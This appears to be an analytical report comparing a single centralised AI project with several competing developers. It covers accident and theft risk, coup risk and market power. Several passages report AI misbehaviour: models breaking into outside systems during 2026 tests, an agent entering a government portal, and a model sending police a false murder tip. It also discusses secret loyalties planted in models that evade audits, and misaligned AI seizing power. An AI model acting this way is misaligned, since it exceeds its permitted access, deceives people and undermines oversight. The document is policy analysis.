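These events don't show whether a single developer would have paused for longer. Without a rival, it would have had less to fear from pausing, but it would also have lost a critic that could point out its faults. Nor do the summer's pauses show whether competitors can slow down together, since both companies had problems of their own to fix. Better evidence would be a developer slowing because another had done so.

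## Does each additional developer raise the risk of an accident or a theft?

Each additional developer probably raises the risk of an accident, though less than proportionally, because developers share methods and suppliers. The effect on theft is harder to judge because a single project would probably have better defences than several, but foreign governments would also try harder to break into it.

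### The argument from more draws

Aaron Scher, who writes about AI governance, replied on the discussion site LessWrong to Forethought's comparison of one Western project with several. Scher compares building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn. Some balls are systems that do what their developers intend, and others are misaligned. More projects mean more draws, which raises the chance that somebody draws a misaligned system. Scher thinks a bad draw would do more harm than a good draw would do good, and concludes that there should be fewer projects under tighter control.

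A race between developers would make this worse, since careless developers build more misaligned systems and hurried ones build more systems altogether. But even without a race, ten developers taking their time would probably build more systems than one, and each system could be misaligned.

The formula for the chance that at least one of n research teams succeeds also applies to harm. If each of n developers independently has a probability p of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Scher uses 5% as a hypothetical value for the risk from one draw.

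| Developers | Risk of 1% each | Risk of 5% each | Risk of 20% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| 2 | 2% | 10% | 36% |
| 3 | 3% | 14% | 49% |
| 5 | 5% | 23% | 67% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% | 89% |

When each developer's risk is small, the total risk grows almost in proportion to the number of developers, but at higher levels of risk the first few developers account for most of the total. At 20% each, a second developer adds 16 percentage points to the total, while a sixth adds fewer than 7. If the risk is that high, merging six developers into five would reduce the total only slightly, and a large reduction would require merging nearly all of them.

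Each dangerous model a developer trains is also a separate chance of an accident or theft, so one developer that trains five in a row creates five chances. A merged project lowers the risk only if it trains fewer such models than the separate firms would have. It might not train fewer if it paid for several teams and back-up runs, as the Manhattan Project did.

### Does the risk per developer stay the same?

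The formula holds p constant, but a merger could raise or lower it. If the merger ended a race and lowered p from 5% to 3%, replacing five developers with one would cut the total risk from 23% to 3%. If the single project became careless because no competitor was checking its work, p would rise, but it would have to exceed 23% before the project was more dangerous than the five developers.

Regulation could also lower p, each developer's risk, without a merger. Five developers would together be as safe as one with a 5% risk if each cut its own risk to about 1%. Developers sometimes accept delays for safety. According to Associated Press' *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026), Anthropic put off training its newest model by at least six weeks to make sure it met safety standards. Nobody knows how much such a delay lowers the risk of a catastrophe,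 so the fivefold cut is only a reference point.

More developers also make more attempts to find a reliable way of keeping their models safe. Suppose each has a 40% chance of succeeding. A single developer then has a 60% chance of failing. With five independent developers, there is a 92% chance that at least one succeeds, but also a 99% chance that at least one fails. The 92% matters more if a success spreads to the other developers, and the 99% matters more if one failure is enough to ruin everyone.

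Scher considered three ways one responsible developer might help the others, and guessed how likely each would be to change catastrophic risk meaningfully if it happened. The guesses were 75% for sharing a method that keeps even very capable models safe, 30% for strong experimental evidence that standard training produces AI that seeks power, and 20% for developing good safety practices. However, Scher did not want to rely on companies sharing such valuable secrets voluntarily, and had seen them share little safety research that was useful in products.

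### The incidents of 2026

The formula also assumes that one developer's failure does not make another's more likely. In 2026, models from four leading developers broke into outside organisations' systems during tests. The Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) lists when the companies disclosed the main incidents.

| Developer | Whose systems its models entered | Date of disclosure |
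|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face, another AI company | 21 July |
| Anthropic | Three organisations | 30 July |
| Meta | One company | 5 August |
| Google | Three companies | 18 September |

Most of these four failures had the same cause. Meta, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had all hired Irregular, a firm that tests how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. Irregular confirmed in September that the breaches in its tests of the four developers' models were part of the same issue, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*.

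OpenAI blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular. The test systems had a live internet connection, although the models had been told they were in a simulation. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) therefore argues that the episode reveals more about how companies manage their suppliers than about four models escaping control.

Other incidents had different causes. The Associated Press does not link the attack on Hugging Face to Irregular. It also reports that an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government portal for health statistics in June, and that an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder in July. Developers therefore share some risks but not all of them.

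At least one catastrophe is less likely when developers' risks share a cause. If each of five developers had a 5% risk of catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 23% if the risks were independent, but 9% if four-fifths of each developer's risk came from a single cause that would affect all of them. However, if that shared cause occurred, no unaffected developer would be left to help.

A merger would not have removed the problem with Irregular's tests, because a single project could have hired the same firm. It might also have made the problem harder for outsiders to discover, because there would have been no earlier announcement by a competitor to prompt them to ask about it. When Meta disclosed its breach, a spokesperson for Irregular linked it to the issue Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. Google confirmed its breaches only after a newspaper asked about them, seven weeks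 after Anthropic's announcement.

None of these incidents was a catastrophe, and they provide little evidence about how likely one is. Google reported that its model stopped by itself in all three cases. Anthropic found no evidence that its models had tried to evade human oversight or coordinate with each other, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. People could still find the damage and warn those affected, although this sometimes took months.

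### Could other developers contain a failure?

Having several developers may be safer if the well-behaved systems can stop a dangerous one. They might find the weaknesses it would exploit, detect its attacks or help people shut it down. A misaligned system built by a single project would have no equally capable opponent.

Suppose again that each developer has an independent 5% risk of a failure that would become a catastrophe unless contained, and that nobody could contain the failure if there were only one developer. Two developers would be as safe as one if the rest of the world contained 49% of such failures. The required share rises to 78% for five developers and 88% for ten, so containment would have to be quite reliable to make up for a large number of developers.

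Scher doubts that it would be reliable, because attacking is often easier than defending. People are easy to kill and to threaten, and engineered diseases and autonomous weapons seem to favour the attacker. Scher expects that a group trying to destroy humanity would defeat a group with similar resources trying to protect it. Assassins have killed about 8% of American presidents in office, which Scher cites as evidence that determined attackers often succeed. This is weak support for a claim about all of humanity, since killing one person is far easier than killing everyone.

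A stronger argument is that defenders would face many threats and have to cope with all of them. Scher expects very advanced AI to compress about 100 years of technological progress into five years, which would produce many lethal technologies in quick succession. If defenders had a 95% chance of coping with each of ten such technologies, and the outcomes were independent, they would have only about a 60% chance of coping with all ten.

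Scher accepts that some defences would work, but thinks most resemble centralisation, such as government control over who may use large amounts of computing power. Forethought uses "centralisation" more narrowly, to mean a single organisation training all the models. A strict licensing system could prevent many dangerous draws and still leave several developers in business, so part of this disagreement is about what the word means.

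The case for relying on other developers and on ordinary security is fairly good for today's models. It would be much weaker if a system could design a weapon that spread faster than anyone could respond.

### The unilateralist's curse

Several careful developers can still cause harm if any one of them can act alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg described this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). When each member of a group can take the same action without the others' consent, whether it happens depends on the most optimistic member. The larger the group, the more likely that at least one member is too optimistic about the action.

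In one example, five developers have similar models, and publishing the weights of any one of them would do $1 billion more harm than good. Each developer separately estimates the net benefit, with a normally distributed error that has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $1 billion. A developer publishes if its estimate is positive, which has a 16% chance of happening. The table also shows the results for a net harm of $2 billion.

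| True net harm | One developer decides | Any of five can publish | Majority of five must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 16% | 58% | 3% |
| $2 billion | 2% | 11% | 0.01% |

The curse more than triples the chance of a harmful publication, but if the five developers bound themselves to a majority vote, the chance would be lower than for a single project with one decision-maker. A single project could get the same benefit by asking five independent advisers to vote. In either case, the benefit shrinks if everyone relies on the same faulty evidence.

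Scher separates the unilateralist's curse from the argument about draws. The curse arises because developers disagree about the value of an action, and better information or a vote can reduce the problem. The draws would remain dangerous even if all developers agreed on the risk, because each new system could still turn out badly.

### Stealing the weights

Whoever steals a model's weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and the developer cannot take the copy back. A thief with enough chips could also use the stolen model to develop better models. A theft might save a Chinese developer about seven months, which is Finke's estimate of the American lead.

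An organisation's attack surface is everything an intruder could use to get in, including computers, buildings, suppliers and employees whom a spy could bribe or threaten. Each developer has its own security system, and a thief needs to defeat only one of them. Forethought points out that the number of people and buildings depends more on the developers' combined size than on how many developers there are. If three developers with 100 staff each merged into one project with 1,000 staff, there would be two fewer security systems but 700 more people who might leak something.

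Scher illustrates the risk of theft with openly invented numbers. If a thief has a 50% chance of success against any one project, and the chances are independent, the chance of at least one theft is 88% when there are three projects. The thief may have to divide its effort among the three, which might lower its chance to 33% each, but the chance of at least one theft would still be 70%.

Differences in security between developers raise the risk of theft further, because thieves can choose the weakest target. If a thief's chances of success against three developers are 10%, 30% and 60%, the average is 33%, but a thief who can attack only one will choose the developer with the 60% chance. Scher expects a single government project to take security at least as seriously as the average company. But this comparison assumes that all three developers have equally good models. If the least secure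 developer is six months behind, its weights are worth less to a thief.

A single project could also spend more on defence than any one of the firms it replaced, and Forethought expects it would have access to the government's best security. But its model would be a more valuable target. If a merger extended the American lead to 12 months, stealing the weights would save a Chinese developer that much time. China might also take the merger as a sign that the United States considered AI decisive, and begin serious attacks before the project had finished building its defences. An early theft would do less damage if the models were still weak, but the defences might still be unfinished when the models became dangerous.

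### RAND's security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sets out five levels of protection and describes the kind of attack that a developer at each level could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers | Typical budget for the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and disloyal employees | up to $1 million |
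| 4 | Leading states' routine operations | up to $10 million |
| 5 | Leading states' highest-priority operations | up to $1 billion |

On this scale, a merger could improve a project's defences and still leave it more exposed. Suppose three developers have level 3 protection and foreign states attack them only with routine operations. If they merge and reach level 4, the merged project can probably stop those operations. But if the merger makes it a top priority for a foreign state, it needs level 5, and the attackers may spend 100 times as much as on a routine operation.

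Forethought therefore argues that centralising would probably make dangerous models less likely to spread widely, because stronger defences would keep out more criminals and less capable states. It sees centralising as less likely to stop theft by China, which has more skill and money than most attackers and would have a stronger motive after a merger.

### Could a government protect several projects?

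Forethought thinks the American government could and would provide or require strong security for several projects. Companies would have a large financial incentive to meet the standard if they could not sell frontier models otherwise. Forethought sees no reason in principle why the government could not secure more than one project, but says its researchers are not experts on the subject. It lists being wrong about security among the main ways its preference for several projects could be mistaken.

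A more specific version of this view is that the government could bring between two and five projects up to level 4, and perhaps level 5. Critics reply that several projects are only as secure as the weakest one, and that more projects mean more people who know the secrets. But the weakest developer only needs to be secure enough for the models it holds, even if a single project could be more secure.

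Even when each developer is well protected, having more of them adds some risk of theft. If the government held each developer's chance of having its weights stolen to 2% a year, five independent developers would have about a 10% chance of at least one theft a year. A single project with the same protection would be safer unless it attracted enough extra attacks to raise its own risk about fivefold.

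Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle to protecting several developers. If the highest level of protection cost $5 billion per developer, protecting five would cost $25 billion, about a tenth of what the largest American data-centre owners spent on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026. The supply of experienced security staff and the attention of intelligence agencies are harder to increase. If there are only enough specialists to protect one project well, dividing them among five could leave all five vulnerable.

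Companies already make some sacrifices for security. According to NDTV, Anthropic disclosed in the filing for its share sale that it had delayed pre-training of a new frontier model by more than a month to strengthen its safeguards against theft. It also warned that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors. A security standard that applied to every developer would make these pauses less of a disadvantage.

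## Could one dominant project let a small group seize political power?

A single dominant project would probably make it easier for a small group to seize political power, though nobody knows how much easier, because no domestic rival would have models good enough to expose or resist the attempt. Keeping several developers would not remove the danger, since one of them might pull far ahead or a government might take control of them all.

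A coup is an illegal takeover of a government. In a self-coup, people who already hold office take powers they don't legally have, for example by cancelling elections. A national AI project could make either easier, because it would give both executives and elected leaders access to its models.

### How a merger would concentrate power

In Forethought's comparison of one Western project with several, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson describe three effects of a merger. The most direct is that rival developers disappear. The remaining project gains their resources and escapes their scrutiny, which might have revealed that its models favoured their maker. A merger also removes the competition that pushes developers to show that their models serve society and not just the company.

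People outside the project would also have less access to advanced models. Competing developers have to sell good models quickly and cheaply or lose customers, whereas a single project could keep its best model for its own staff. Hadshar and Davidson expect this to weaken everyone else considerably, because they are considering future systems far more powerful than today's chatbots.

One reader of Forethought's note objected that a monopolist would have plenty of reason to sell access to its models because it could charge very high prices, while competing companies might not sell at all. Suppose a service costs $10 million to open and would earn a lone seller $100 million. If several companies opened one, competition would push prices down to running costs and each would lose its $10 million, so they might all prefer to sell nothing. The reader considered this unlikely in practice, and today's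 developers do sell access to their models. Even if high prices led a single project to sell, it could offer weaker models at a large mark-up and use its strongest ones to extend its lead.

Competing developers sometimes hold models back too. According to a 2026 article in War on the Rocks, a defence and foreign policy website, Anthropic first shared Claude Mythos 5 with a limited group so that trusted organisations could fix security weaknesses, and OpenAI delayed the release of its most advanced model.

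The third effect is closer integration with the government. The president can work closely with only a limited number of projects, so a single project would get more attention than any one of several. It would also gain access to more of the state's other resources, and the project and the government would become less independent of each other. With four companies and a government, five organisations might object to an abuse, but after a full merger there might be only one.

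How much a merger would raise the risk of a small group seizing power depends on what would happen without the merger. In *New 80k problem profile*, Hadshar points out that automation could empower small groups with large AI workforces and might give one developer a huge lead in capability. Its competitors could then do little to restrain it, so merging the projects would add less risk.

A merger of American developers could even spread power more equally between countries. Without one, the developers might get so far ahead that the United States could dominate the world. If merging slowed them down, China would keep more power. Forethought gives this possibility little weight because it depends on many conditions.

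### Three routes to an AI-enabled coup

In a 2025 Forethought report, *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar identified three ways advanced AI could help a small group seize power. It could replace the people whose cooperation a coup needs, it could be secretly loyal to the group, or the group could have exclusive access to the strongest systems.

People who plan a coup usually need many others, including soldiers and officials, to help them or stand aside, and any of these can refuse or warn the public. Suppose each has a 5% chance of exposing the plot, independently of the others. A plot that needs 100 people then has a 0.6% chance of staying secret, but one that needs only ten has a 60% chance. If obedient AI systems did the work of the other 90, the planners would no longer need most of the people who might have stopped them.

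Control by a small group would matter most in an army that relied on AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that a country's enemies, staff at the companies that build the army's systems, or leaders already in office might take control of the army.

Having several developers only partly protects against a small group seizing power. If different companies supplied the AI systems for different parts of the army, no single company's staff could take over all of it. But a president who lawfully commands the whole army could give orders to every system, whoever built it. Protection against a self-coup would depend more on whether the systems refused illegal orders.

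A secret loyalty is an undetected bias in a model towards its developers or another small group. The model might slant its advice in their favour. Forethought expects a merger to make such loyalties easier to hide, because fewer independent experts could find them. How much rivals help depends on how good their tests are. If each of four rivals has an independent 20% chance of finding a secret loyalty, there is a 59% chance that at least one finds it, but this falls to 8% if each has a 2% chance.

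Early evidence suggests that secret loyalties are hard to detect by testing a model from outside. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), outside tests found few of the loyalties that researchers had planted in models, while checks of the training data worked reliably. A rival can usually test a developer's model but cannot see its training data. Inspectors with a legal right to examine the data might therefore protect the public better than a rival would. They could also inspect a single project, as long as its leaders did not control the inspectors.

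Racing can also weaken these safeguards. Hadshar and Davidson acknowledge that fierce competition may make it easier for chief executives to justify moving fast without proper checks and balances.

The number of developers matters most for exclusive access to the best systems. When several companies have similar models, a group that controls one of them faces opponents with comparable tools. The leaders of a single project would face no such opponents in their own country, and would not have to sell their best systems to keep up with competitors.

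Five rival developers would offer little protection against a small group seizing power if one of them were far enough ahead to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Forethought worries about this kind of advantage, which Davidson tends to define as control of more than 99% of economic output that the holder can keep indefinitely.

### More leaders who might try

Keeping several developers also puts more people in a position to attempt a takeover. But each leader would have less power and face more capable opponents, so an attempt should be less likely to succeed.

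Suppose each project has a 2% chance of having a leader who would try to seize power, and an attempt would succeed half the time if there were only one project. The last column of the table shows how low the success rate would have to be with several projects for them to be as safe as one.

| Projects | Chance that at least one leader tries | Success rate that gives a 1% overall risk |
|---|---|---|
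| 1 | 2.0% | 50% |
| 2 | 4.0% | 25% |
| 3 | 5.9% | 17% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 10% |

Five projects would be safer than one if other people could stop more than nine in ten attempts to seize power. This seems possible if the developers are roughly level and watch each other closely, but much less likely if one has a large lead. Collusion would also weaken the protection, because three companies acting together could be almost as dangerous as one. The percentages are invented to illustrate that extra developers reduce the risk only if they can stop an attempt.

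### Dependence on one organisation

One objection to a single project applies even if nobody in it plans a coup. If one organisation could overpower everyone else, other people and countries could do as they liked only as long as it left them alone. The philosopher Philip Pettit understands freedom as the absence of this kind of domination. On that view, a slave with a kind master is still unfree, so good intentions would not make the project's power legitimate.

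Power might also change those intentions. Most people depend on others who are about as powerful as they are, which gives them reasons to keep promises and listen to criticism. Leaders who no longer needed anyone's cooperation would lose many of those reasons. The project would also attract people who want power, so a careful founder's successor might be much less careful.

An international coalition would have a better claim to legitimacy than one company or country, especially if citizens had agreed to the project and could oversee it. But getting that agreement takes time, and there might be little of it if AI were advancing quickly.

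These are reasons to worry about a single project, but the alternatives may not be better. Separate developers may find it harder to agree on high safety standards, and a catastrophe would also take away people's freedom.

### The comparison with nuclear launch

The American president alone decides whether to launch nuclear weapons. War on the Rocks compares this power with that of AI executives such as Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who can release models that other people might eventually use to harm millions. According to a New Yorker profile, one of Altman's former colleagues doubted that he should have "his finger on the button."

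The US president faces more formal restraints than AI executives do. Voters choose the president, Congress can impeach, the 25th Amendment allows an unfit president to be removed, and military officers can refuse an order that breaks the laws of armed conflict. AI executives answer mainly to investors, and Anthropic's co-founders can outvote their investors. Employees can resign in protest, but the executives still decide what to release.

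War on the Rocks concludes that the same oversight and regulations should apply to every developer. A government project would go further by putting frontier AI under a leader whom voters can remove, but it would also add AI to the powers that leader already controls. Officers can refuse an unlawful order only while people are needed to carry it out, and an automated force might obey it.

Sole authority is controversial even for nuclear weapons. Polls show most Americans are uncomfortable with it, and members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to use the weapons first. In some other nuclear-armed countries, more than one person makes the decision to use them.

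### Would separate companies stay independent?

A government may not need to merge companies to control them. One reader of Forethought's note expects the American government to take control of AGI projects before they transform society, but to leave them separate. It could use emergency powers, pass new laws, or send officials to ask the companies to keep them informed about important decisions. If five companies all took orders from the same president, their separation would offer little protection against a self-coup.

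A dispute between Anthropic and the Department of Defense shows both the pressure a government can apply and the limits of that pressure. Anthropic lost a contract because it refused to give way on the use of its models for lethal autonomous weapons and surveillance. The department then designated the company a "supply chain risk", which courts found unlawful, according to War on the Rocks.

Because Anthropic is a separate company, it could refuse the department's terms and remain in business. Engineers in a government project could resign, but no independent company would be there to resist on their behalf. However, a government refused by one company can approach other developers, so one company's resistance may not change what the military can do.

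A government project could be more accountable than private companies, though much would depend on who ran it. One reader of the note feared that President Trump would appoint somebody who didn't understand the dangers or care about them. One author thought that a typical government-led project would be little better than companies at keeping misaligned models out of use, but that a well-designed one with responsible leaders could be far better.

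The law could also restrict a single project, for example by banning it from political lobbying or investing in media companies. Hadshar and Davidson think such restrictions would be less robust than competition, because a government can change its own policy, whereas a company that stops selling good models loses customers. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, also warns that people in authority might remove safeguards that become inconvenient. It considers power concentration one of the world's most pressing problems, but cautions that badly executed attempts to solve it could backfire.

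*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that concentration does not by itself lead to catastrophe or a permanent loss of power. Anyone who predicts such an outcome must explain why the ways of correcting abuses would fail. *AI-enabled coups* provides part of the explanation, because obedient machines would make refusals by soldiers and officials less effective. But courts, elections and rival politicians might still stop a plot before anyone had enough of these machines. The evidence on secret loyalties covers only one step on the path to a coup.

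### Forethought's verdict and its premises

Forethought's best guess is that centralising would probably be harmful on balance because concentrated power is dangerous. Hadshar and Davidson believe that a permanent dictatorship, or a world in which few people have any influence, could lose much of the value of the future. They had not seen a plan for a single project whose safeguards came close to being strong enough. They also expect the benefits to be small, since governments could regulate racing and protect several projects, and a merger would push China to speed up.

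The verdict also depends on how likely misaligned AI is to cause a catastrophe. The authors put the chance below 10%, lower than many other estimates. Suppose a merger would cut this chance by a tenth but raise the chance of a permanent dictatorship by 3 percentage points, and that both outcomes are equally bad. If the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10%, the merger removes 1 point of risk and adds 3. If it is 50%, the merger removes 5 points and adds 3, so it reduces the total risk. The authors doubt that the danger from misaligned AI outweighs the danger from concentrated power, but they have not modelled the trade-off.

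A reader argued that the whole conclusion depended on this low estimate. The reader said that if AI is likely to take control from humans, it matters less which humans run the project, and that they would prefer almost any human group to an AI takeover. One of the authors replied that centralising might not help even if the chance of an AI takeover were much higher, because it could intensify the race with China. The author also thought it unclear whether a human dictatorship would be better than an AI one.

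The risks of a coup and of misalignment are also connected. A comment on *AI-enabled coups* argues that a group using AI to seize power would probably make it very easy for misaligned systems to seize power themselves, because the group would have to trust the AI during the coup and could not easily use people to control it. People who think misalignment is more dangerous therefore have reason to fear coups more, as well as to want fewer developers.

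*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues that some AI systems already function as centres of power in their own right. It proposes treating them as a separate actor in society, with checks and balances between AI, people, companies and the state. On this view, it is not enough to ask which people control the project.

The premise about regulation looks weaker than it did when Forethought published the note in December 2024. Governments could still regulate racing between companies, but the American government has so far settled for the voluntary White House Accord.

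Forethought is more confident that the design of projects matters than that several projects are better than one. It expects a larger difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement than between the two arrangements. Both need a competent government to work well, either to run the single project or to regulate the companies. A country that could not be trusted with one might therefore also struggle with the other.

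The verdict is also narrower than a general case for more developers. In a later comment under the note, one author said they had become more worried about racing. They still thought that two projects were probably better than one, but also that two were probably better than six.

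## Who gains and who loses income when few firms own the best models?

If only a few firms own the best models, their shareholders gain and their customers pay more. Workers whom AI replaces lose income even if many developers compete, so breaking up a monopoly would not restore their wages. OpenAI's rough figures for 2025 suggest it already charges well above its running costs, but it spends the difference on research.

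### Lost wages and monopoly profit

Suppose a company pays 100 office workers $60,000 a year each, and AI can do half of their work. It dismisses 50 people, who lose $3 million a year between them. If competing developers sell the AI at its running cost of $500,000 a year, the company saves $2.5 million, and competition in its own market may force it to pass the saving on as lower prices. If a monopolist charges $2 million, the company saves only $1 million and the developer makes a $1.5 million profit, while the workers' loss is the same.

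A monopoly may slow the loss of jobs by charging high prices, since this company would keep its staff at any price above $3 million. But a monopolist that could charge each customer a different price would charge each one just less than the wages it would save. The workers would still lose their jobs, and the developer would take nearly all of the saving.

Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that up to 49% of workers could eventually have at least half of their tasks exposed to language models. This is not a forecast of job losses, because AI could either help with an exposed task or take it over. They also want the same liability and licensing rules to apply to AI and people. If a human adviser has to pay for a serious mistake and the seller of an AI adviser does not, employers may choose the AI even when it does worse work.

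### The markup rule

The markup rule gives the price at which a firm makes the most profit:

(price − marginal cost) / price = 1 / elasticity of demand

Suppose a model's marginal cost, the cost of serving one more request, is $2 per million tokens. Elasticity is the percentage of its sales that a firm loses when it raises its price by 1%. A monopolist that faces an elasticity of 2 charges $4, so half of the price is markup. A competitive seller of the same model might face an elasticity of 20, because its customers can easily switch, and would charge about $2.11.

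The table adds markets with two and four sellers, assuming that market demand has an elasticity of 2 and that customers would buy a billion units of a million tokens each at $4 per unit. Each seller decides how much to offer, taking its rivals' output as given. The customers' gain is the most they would have paid minus what they do pay.

| Sellers | Elasticity each faces | Price | Sellers' total profit before training costs ($ billion) | Customers' gain ($ billion) |
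|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | $4.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 4 | $2.67 | 1.50 | 6.00 |
| 4 | 8 | $2.29 | 0.88 | 7.00 |
| 10 | 20 | $2.11 | 0.38 | 7.60 |

Merging four sellers into one would add $1.1 billion to profits and cost customers $3 billion. The other $1.9 billion is lost because customers buy less at the higher price. If each seller had spent $200 million on training, the merger would also save $600 million by avoiding three training runs, but that is less than a third of the $1.9 billion lost. Before the merger, those training costs would have left the four sellers with $75 million of their $7 billion revenue, or about 1%. A firm can therefore charge well above its running costs and still make little profit.

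In November 2024, the leading models were close substitutes. Korinek and Vipra calculated from users' votes that the top-ranked model would beat the fourth-ranked one on only 58% of requests. But Goldstein and Salib point out that some people prefer Claude's manner to ChatGPT's, or find one model better at programming and another at mathematics. These differences help several developers survive, but they also let each charge more.

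### Two forecasts

Korinek and Vipra warn that if AI could do any intellectual work and a few firms controlled it, those firms would gain unprecedented power, because the whole economy would depend on their models. They also expect that a firm whose competitors had all failed could earn monopoly profits, as some online platforms did. Both warnings depend on the market becoming concentrated and on AI becoming very important. Korinek and Vipra cite the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expected generative AI to add only 0.07% a year to growth over the coming decade. If he is right, they think the market's structure would hardly matter.

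Goldstein and Salib describe a very different possibility. By 2045 the world economy has grown to $672 trillion a year, and four developers have automated about 6% of it. Each has $10 trillion in revenue, roughly 15 times as much as Walmart or Amazon today. But fierce competition keeps their profits to 1% of revenue, about the same as American grocery stores. Each makes $100 billion in profit, a smaller share of world output than Google's profit is now. Investors do poorly, most of the gains go to other people, and wealth inequality falls. Goldstein and Salib call this scenario plausible but not overwhelmingly likely.

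The two forecasts differ mainly in their assumptions about whether competitors can keep up. Goldstein and Salib assume that competitors will keep following the leader closely, so customers can always find a model nearly as good as the leader's. Korinek and Vipra worry that the leader's own models could speed up its research until no competitor's model is a close substitute.

Suppose that happened in the 2045 scenario, and demand for AI as a whole had an elasticity of 2. The only remaining seller would roughly double the price. Customers would buy about a quarter as much, and revenue would halve to $20 trillion. About $10 trillion of this would be profit, 25 times what the four competitors would have earned together.

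Goldstein and Salib's claim about inequality is weaker than their claim about developers' profits. They accept that a supplier such as the chip manufacturer TSMC could take the gains, and they hope AI will make it cheaper to start a small business. But cheaper services alone would not make up for losing a $60,000 salary, and Goldstein and Salib do not say what happens to wages in their scenario.

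### Profits and share prices so far

Goldstein and Salib's figures for OpenAI imply a markup much larger than 1%. In 2025, the company had about 62% of its revenue left after the cost of serving its users. The markup rule would then give an elasticity of only about 1.6. This estimate is very rough, because the cost also covers users who pay nothing, and a growing company may not set prices to maximise current profit.

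Even so, what was left did not cover OpenAI's projected spending on research computing. Goldstein and Salib attribute frontier developers' losses mainly to spending on research and growth, not to earlier investments that failed. If competition forces developers to spend this much, a monopolist could cut its research budget and keep more of its revenue as profit.

Shareholders can gain long before a developer makes a profit, because they can sell their shares if the price rises. SpaceX, which owns the developer SpaceXAI, sold shares to the public at $135 each in June 2026. Days later they were trading above $200, which valued the company at $2.64 trillion, according to Fortune (2026). This price also reflects SpaceX's rocket and satellite businesses, and it could fall if investors have overestimated future profits.

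### Differences between countries

AI computing power is distributed very unequally between countries. Epoch AI estimates that the United States, with about 4% of the world's people, received about 72% of the capacity added since 2022. China, with about 17% of the people, received about 10%. All other countries, with nearly four-fifths of the world's people, received the remaining 18%. The United States received about 75 times as much per person as these other countries.

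Use is less concentrated than ownership. ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, and the United States has about 340 million people, so at least 70% of users must live elsewhere. Many people therefore benefit from computers in another country, but their own countries may receive little of the income. The American government can tax the profit when an American customer pays an American developer a markup, but most of the money leaves Kenya when a Kenyan customer pays the same markup.

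Countries without a leading developer also have less control over their access to AI. Korinek and Vipra note that Google and Anthropic released the first versions of their models later in Europe. They warn of an "intelligence divide" if strict rules drive foreign companies away. Governments can restrict access too. The US Commerce Department has announced a rule to limit Chinese companies' remote use of AI chips, according to UA.News' *Coding platform Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models*.

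### OpenAI and Cursor

A supplier can also hurt a customer by refusing to sell. Cursor is a programming tool that lets users choose between models from several developers. SpaceX bought it for $60 billion in August 2026 to compete with other companies' coding tools, including OpenAI's Codex. After the sale, Cursor still depended on OpenAI, its new owner's competitor, for some of its models.

On 28 August, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November and would not provide any future models. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* explained that OpenAI could not trust SpaceX to respect its terms of service, and pointed out that Elon Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated them. The contract let OpenAI cancel within a limited time after Cursor changed owners.

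*OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), by the market research firm IDC, argues that the decision made access to models a competitive weapon and strengthened OpenAI's Codex. OpenAI could have had good reason to distrust SpaceX and still have gained from weakening a competitor.

Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said the company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure", but that OpenAI's models served only about 5% of Cursor's user traffic. Users could also have reached the models through their own OpenAI accounts or through cloud services, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. On the day of the announcement, Anthropic promised Cursor more computing power for Claude.

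OpenAI never carried out the cutoff. It extended Cursor's access on 12 November, and on 2 December it agreed to keep supplying the tool, which SpaceX had renamed Grok Build. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the agreement includes stronger protections on how SpaceX may use the models, but neither company disclosed the price. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* gives several unconfirmed explanations, including that OpenAI may have wanted more revenue before going public.

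The case shows that competition limits a supplier's power. Cursor's annualised revenue was about $4 billion. If revenue were proportional to traffic, OpenAI's withdrawal would have put about $200 million of that at risk, while a single developer supplying every model could have threatened the full $4 billion.

Cursor may lose its alternatives, however. It built its own model, Composer 2, on Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K2.5, but has told two congressional committees that it may phase out Chinese models. Anthropic, like OpenAI, has also restricted access to its models. AI Central's *Access Revoked* recounts that Anthropic limited the coding tool Windsurf's use of Claude in June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI might buy the company, and cut off OpenAI's own access two months later.

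Developers can also withdraw individual models. OpenAI gave six months' notice that it would shut down GPT-5 mini on 11 December 2026. The replacement it recommends costs $1 per million input tokens, up from $0.25, and $5 per million output tokens, up from $2, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026). A customer that used a billion input tokens and 200 million output tokens a month would pay $2,000 instead of $650. Another OpenAI model would cost $200, but the customer would have to check that it was good enough. The developer of an open-weight model can't shut down a copy that a customer runs on its own chips.

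### Sharing the gains

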